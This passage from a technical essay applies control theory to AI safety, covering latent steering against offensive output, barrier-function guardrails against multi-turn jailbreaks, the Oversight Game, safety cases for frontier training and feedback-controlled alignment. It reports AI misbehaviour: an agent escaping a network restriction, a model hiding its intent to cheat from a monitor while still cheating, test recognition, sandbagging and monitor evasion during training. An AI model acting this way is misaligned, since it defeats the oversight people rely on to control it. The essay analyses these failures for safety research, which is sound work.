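Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply the same mathematics within a single answer, treating each new token as a time step. The state is a list of numbers from an intermediate layer of the model. The margin is 0.5 minus a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text so far is offensive. A small network is trained to predict the lowest margin in the rest of the answer. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the program tries small random changes to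 the state and uses the change that gives the highest prediction.

The tests covered five open models with 1.5 to about 20 billion weights. For Llama2-7b, the monitor correctly classified 98 per cent of the answers that turned out offensive and 75 per cent of the harmless ones. Llama2-7b gave offensive answers to about 14 per cent of the prompts in one test set, and at that rate about six in ten alarms would be false. The alarms come on average 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text.

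Steering worked less reliably. It produced acceptable answers to between 54 and 85 per cent of the prompts that otherwise led to an offensive answer, depending on the model. The best competing method did so for between 30 and 48 per cent. The steered answers also fitted the prompts less well. In one example, the steered model avoided a violent passage by asking how the reader would feel in the shoes of a 5,000-millimetre snowstorm.

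The usual guarantee of reachability analysis doesn't carry over, for several reasons. The next token depends on the whole text, while the state is one list of numbers from one layer, so two texts with the same state can continue differently. Karnik and Bansal also assume that the model always chooses the most likely token, whereas chatbots usually choose at random among likely ones. Their value predicts where the answer is heading if nobody intervenes, but doesn't show whether an intervention could still correct it.

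Control barrier functions appear in this work too. Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue used them in 2024 to restrict the choice of the next token. In discrete steps the barrier condition is

h(next text) ≥ (1 − α)h(present text)

With α = 0.2, a text with a margin of 0.5 may continue only with tokens that leave a margin of at least 0.4. The model can nearly always end the answer as a last resort, so the condition is easier to satisfy for text than for a car. The condition is only as reliable as h, which is again a classifier's score for an unfinished sentence.

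Hanjiang Hu, Alexander Robey and Changliu Liu extended the idea in 2025 to conversations with several turns, where a user may lead a model step by step to an answer it would refuse to give if asked directly. They trained a neural barrier function to detect questions that would take the conversation out of the safe set. They report that it protects against such attacks better than other guardrails and better balances safety against unnecessary refusals. Because attackers adapt to the defence, results on known attacks are weak evidence of protection against new ones.

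### Play or ask, trust or oversee

All these filters can overrule the AI system at any time. *The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, covers systems that a person can correct only when the system allows it. At each step, a fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action. The agent and the person then choose at the same time, the agent whether to play (act on the proposal) or ask, and the person whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the person oversees, the person may replace the proposal or shut the system down. In the other three cases, the proposal goes ahead.

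They assume that the game has a potential Φ, now defined on whole policies. It follows that

agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's policy
person's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation and gains by it. The person's policy stays the same, so the agent's gain equals the rise in Φ. The person's value changes by the same amount plus the change in the person's own extra term. Overman and Bayati assume that the extra term doesn't fall, which means the person doesn't benefit merely from being asked more questions. Under this assumption, the person's value can't fall when the agent gains from more autonomy.

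An appendix extends the result to a sequence of such switches. If each one benefits the agent, the person's value never falls along the way. This is a path guarantee of the Lyapunov type, but it covers few paths because it holds only if the person's policy stays fixed, the agent moves only from asking to playing, and each gain is real and not just an estimate from noisy data.

The guarantee also concerns the person's expected value rather than an unsafe set. In the main example, both players lose 50 for a violation and 0.1 for each question. If the agent stops asking in a situation where this raises the risk of a violation by 0.1 percentage points, each player loses 0.05 in expectation and saves 0.1. Both players' expected values therefore rise, even though violations become more frequent.

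If the two sides' rewards differ from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) from one switch. For γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, that is 4, the same loss as from 40 questions, and these losses can add up over a sequence of switches. The inspection game from the earlier sections has no potential, so the result doesn't apply to an AI system that gains from violations the person wants to prevent.

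A separate theorem assumes that rewards are fully shared and that at least one pair of policies never violates the safety constraint. Under these assumptions, the safe pair with the least oversight is an equilibrium, because neither side can do better without giving up safety. The result concerns only a possible endpoint of learning.

### Were violations during learning counted?

Overman and Bayati trained both players in a small grid world. The pretrained policy learned its route before lava appeared on the map, so it walks into the lava. The "human" can only recognise danger and substitute a random safe move. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within the first 2,500 of 5,000 training rounds. By the end, both players were intervening on 28 per cent of steps.

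These figures come from 50 test runs at each checkpoint, in which both players chose their likeliest action. But during training they choose at random according to their current probabilities. At the start, asking and overseeing each happened on about half the steps, so they coincided on only about one step in four, and most of the early training runs probably entered the lava. The published curve doesn't include these runs. Zero violations in 50 test runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6 per cent.

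The shared reward could support a bound on violations during learning. Suppose the players start by always asking and always overseeing, which is safe in this grid world. Each step then lowers the reward by at most 0.25, including a small time penalty, so with γ = 0.99 the value at the start is at least −25. If both players climb the exact gradient in small enough steps, the shared value never falls. Since each violation carries a penalty of 50, the expected number of violations in a run, with later ones discounted, can never exceed 25/50, or one half. With a penalty of 5,000, the limit is 0.005. The bound doesn't apply to the actual training, which started from different policies and used estimated gradients.

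The main experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks with tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion weights played the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and the simulated human oversaw at 99.8 per cent, while both rarely intervened at safe steps. The average reward was 8.4 on new tasks but only 3.5 in training, where 10 per cent of choices were random. Overman and Bayati attribute the gap to random actions that sometimes trigger large penalties. Violations therefore continued during learning, and the reward curve shows them only indirectly. They did no harm in a simulator, but with real accounts and real locks, training would be the dangerous phase.

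### Safety cases for training

In September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction, and OpenAI then proposed safety cases for continuing frontier training, the training of the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. For AI, a case that concerns only the finished model makes an endpoint claim. A case for continuing to train has to cover every model that exists along the way, although not all of its parts are path claims.

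| Part of a possible case | Kind of claim | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agent reaches the outside network | Holds at every moment | Network design that works for any agent |
| A dangerous ability stays below a limit | Holds at every moment | Regular tests and a limit on growth between them |
| A monitor catches attempts to break out | Probability per run | Tests of the monitor on the current model |
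| Operators stop a run before harm occurs | Reachability | Time to stop against time to harm |
| The finished model behaves well | Endpoint | Tests at the end |

The claim that the network isolates the agent comes closest to a theorem. If no physical or logical route leads outside, the agent can't get a message out, whatever it has learned, so the designer can prove an invariant of the network without proving one of the weights. However, the proof covers only the routes that the designer has included, and any service the agent needs for its work may also carry messages.

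The claim about abilities resembles the sampled check of the traffic box. Suppose the limit is a 50 per cent success rate on a set of dangerous tasks and the last test gave 30 per cent. If the rate can't rise by more than 5 percentage points per day, testing again within four days is enough. A developer can estimate this maximum rate from earlier runs, but no theorem limits how fast an ability may grow. The measured margin is also too large if the model performs below its ability in tests.

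Monitoring gives only a probability of escape for each run. If one run in 10,000 contains an attempt to break out and the monitor misses one attempt in 1,000, ten million runs lead to one escape on average. This assumes that both rates stay the same. In reinforcement learning, an undetected escape that leads to a higher reward makes the next attempt more likely, so the attempt rate measured in the first week may be too low by the tenth.

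An agent can keep acting after an alarm until operators stop it. If it takes one action per second and operators need ten minutes to notice the alarm and halt the run, it can take 600 more actions. The safety case then needs evidence that no sequence of 600 actions from the alarm state can cause irreversible harm. Operators can restore the weights from an earlier checkpoint, but they can't undo a data leak. Eventual safety may therefore be enough for harms confined to the weights, but effects on the outside world need the path guarantee.

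Claims about behaviour are the hardest to turn into path guarantees. The certified boxes for weights described earlier would provide such guarantees, since the training program can keep every update inside them, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have updated all the weights only in small networks. A filter around the agent is less demanding, and its theorem still holds when the task policy changes. However, training rewards the learner for finding whatever works, including actions that the monitor wrongly approves. In the driving test, the best text-based guardrail wrongly approved 44 per cent of the unrecoverable actions.

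### Alignment as feedback control

A broader proposal is to treat alignment as a control problem that continues throughout training, on the grounds that nobody can set a model's goals precisely enough at the start for them to survive every later round of learning. Developers would regularly test the model and examine its internal workings, compare the results with a target, and correct deviations through further training or direct changes to the network, much as a cyclist stays upright by correcting each small wobble. Errors at the start would then matter less, and a rough model of the training process may be enough. Developers can also pause training while they measure, which removes the delays that make many physical systems hard to control.

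In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues for formal control theory and proposes an "alignment control stack" of ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to social institutions, to show at which layer each safety measure acts and how the layers affect one another. Engineers already use well-understood controllers in the lower layers, such as power supply and job scheduling. In the middle layers, which contain the training process, the states are high-dimensional and only partly observable. In the table above, the provable claim about the network likewise belongs to the lower layers, and the claims about abilities and behaviour belong higher up.

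To show how control of training might look, Perrier gives a toy model:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise
y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of weights, u is the update that the controller chooses, and y measures behaviour, such as how toxic the AI model's answers are. The controller tries to keep y near a target. This control model assumes that the toxicity score is a known weighted sum of the weights, which is far from true for a neural network.

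Even if the assumption held, the controller wouldn't provide a path guarantee. The model's noise is normally distributed, so some step will eventually cross any limit, as in the section on random noise. Feedback keeps deviations from accumulating, but a guarantee for every step also requires bounded noise. Perrier considers high-probability bounds more realistic than absolute ones for systems like language models, and makes the same point in reply to the criticism that formal methods are infeasible for them.

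Some objections are more basic than noise. A controller needs a state, a model of how its corrections act, and a target, and researchers don't agree on what the state is. A developer can read every weight, but no one knows how to predict from the weights what a model will do in a new situation. Test results are easier to interpret, but two models with identical results can behave differently later, for instance if one has learned to recognise tests. Any notes or files that agents can store between runs are also part of the state.

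In the dynamics of training, the formula for each step is known exactly, but its effect on behaviour isn't. Supporters of feedback reply that a controller can work with a crude model if it pushes in the right direction, but that condition can fail. In 2025 Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI trained a reasoning model with a penalty for written thoughts that revealed an intention to cheat. When the pressure was strong, the model kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down. The measurement improved while the behaviour didn't, so a controller could no longer rely on it. Keeping some measurements out of training avoids this failure, but those measurements then can't drive automatic corrections, and developers who use them to choose among models create a weaker form of the same pressure.

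There is also no complete list of unsafe states for a general-purpose model, whose possible harms range from a bad cooking tip to a break-in at another company. In the oversight game, by contrast, one line at y = 0.5 separated safe from unsafe states, and every certificate depended on it. When there are few legitimate actions, designers can instead list what is permitted. For example, a training environment can allow connections to ten named servers and refuse all others, which also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. This approach fails for the model's answers, because no one can list in advance every sentence a helpful system should be able to write.
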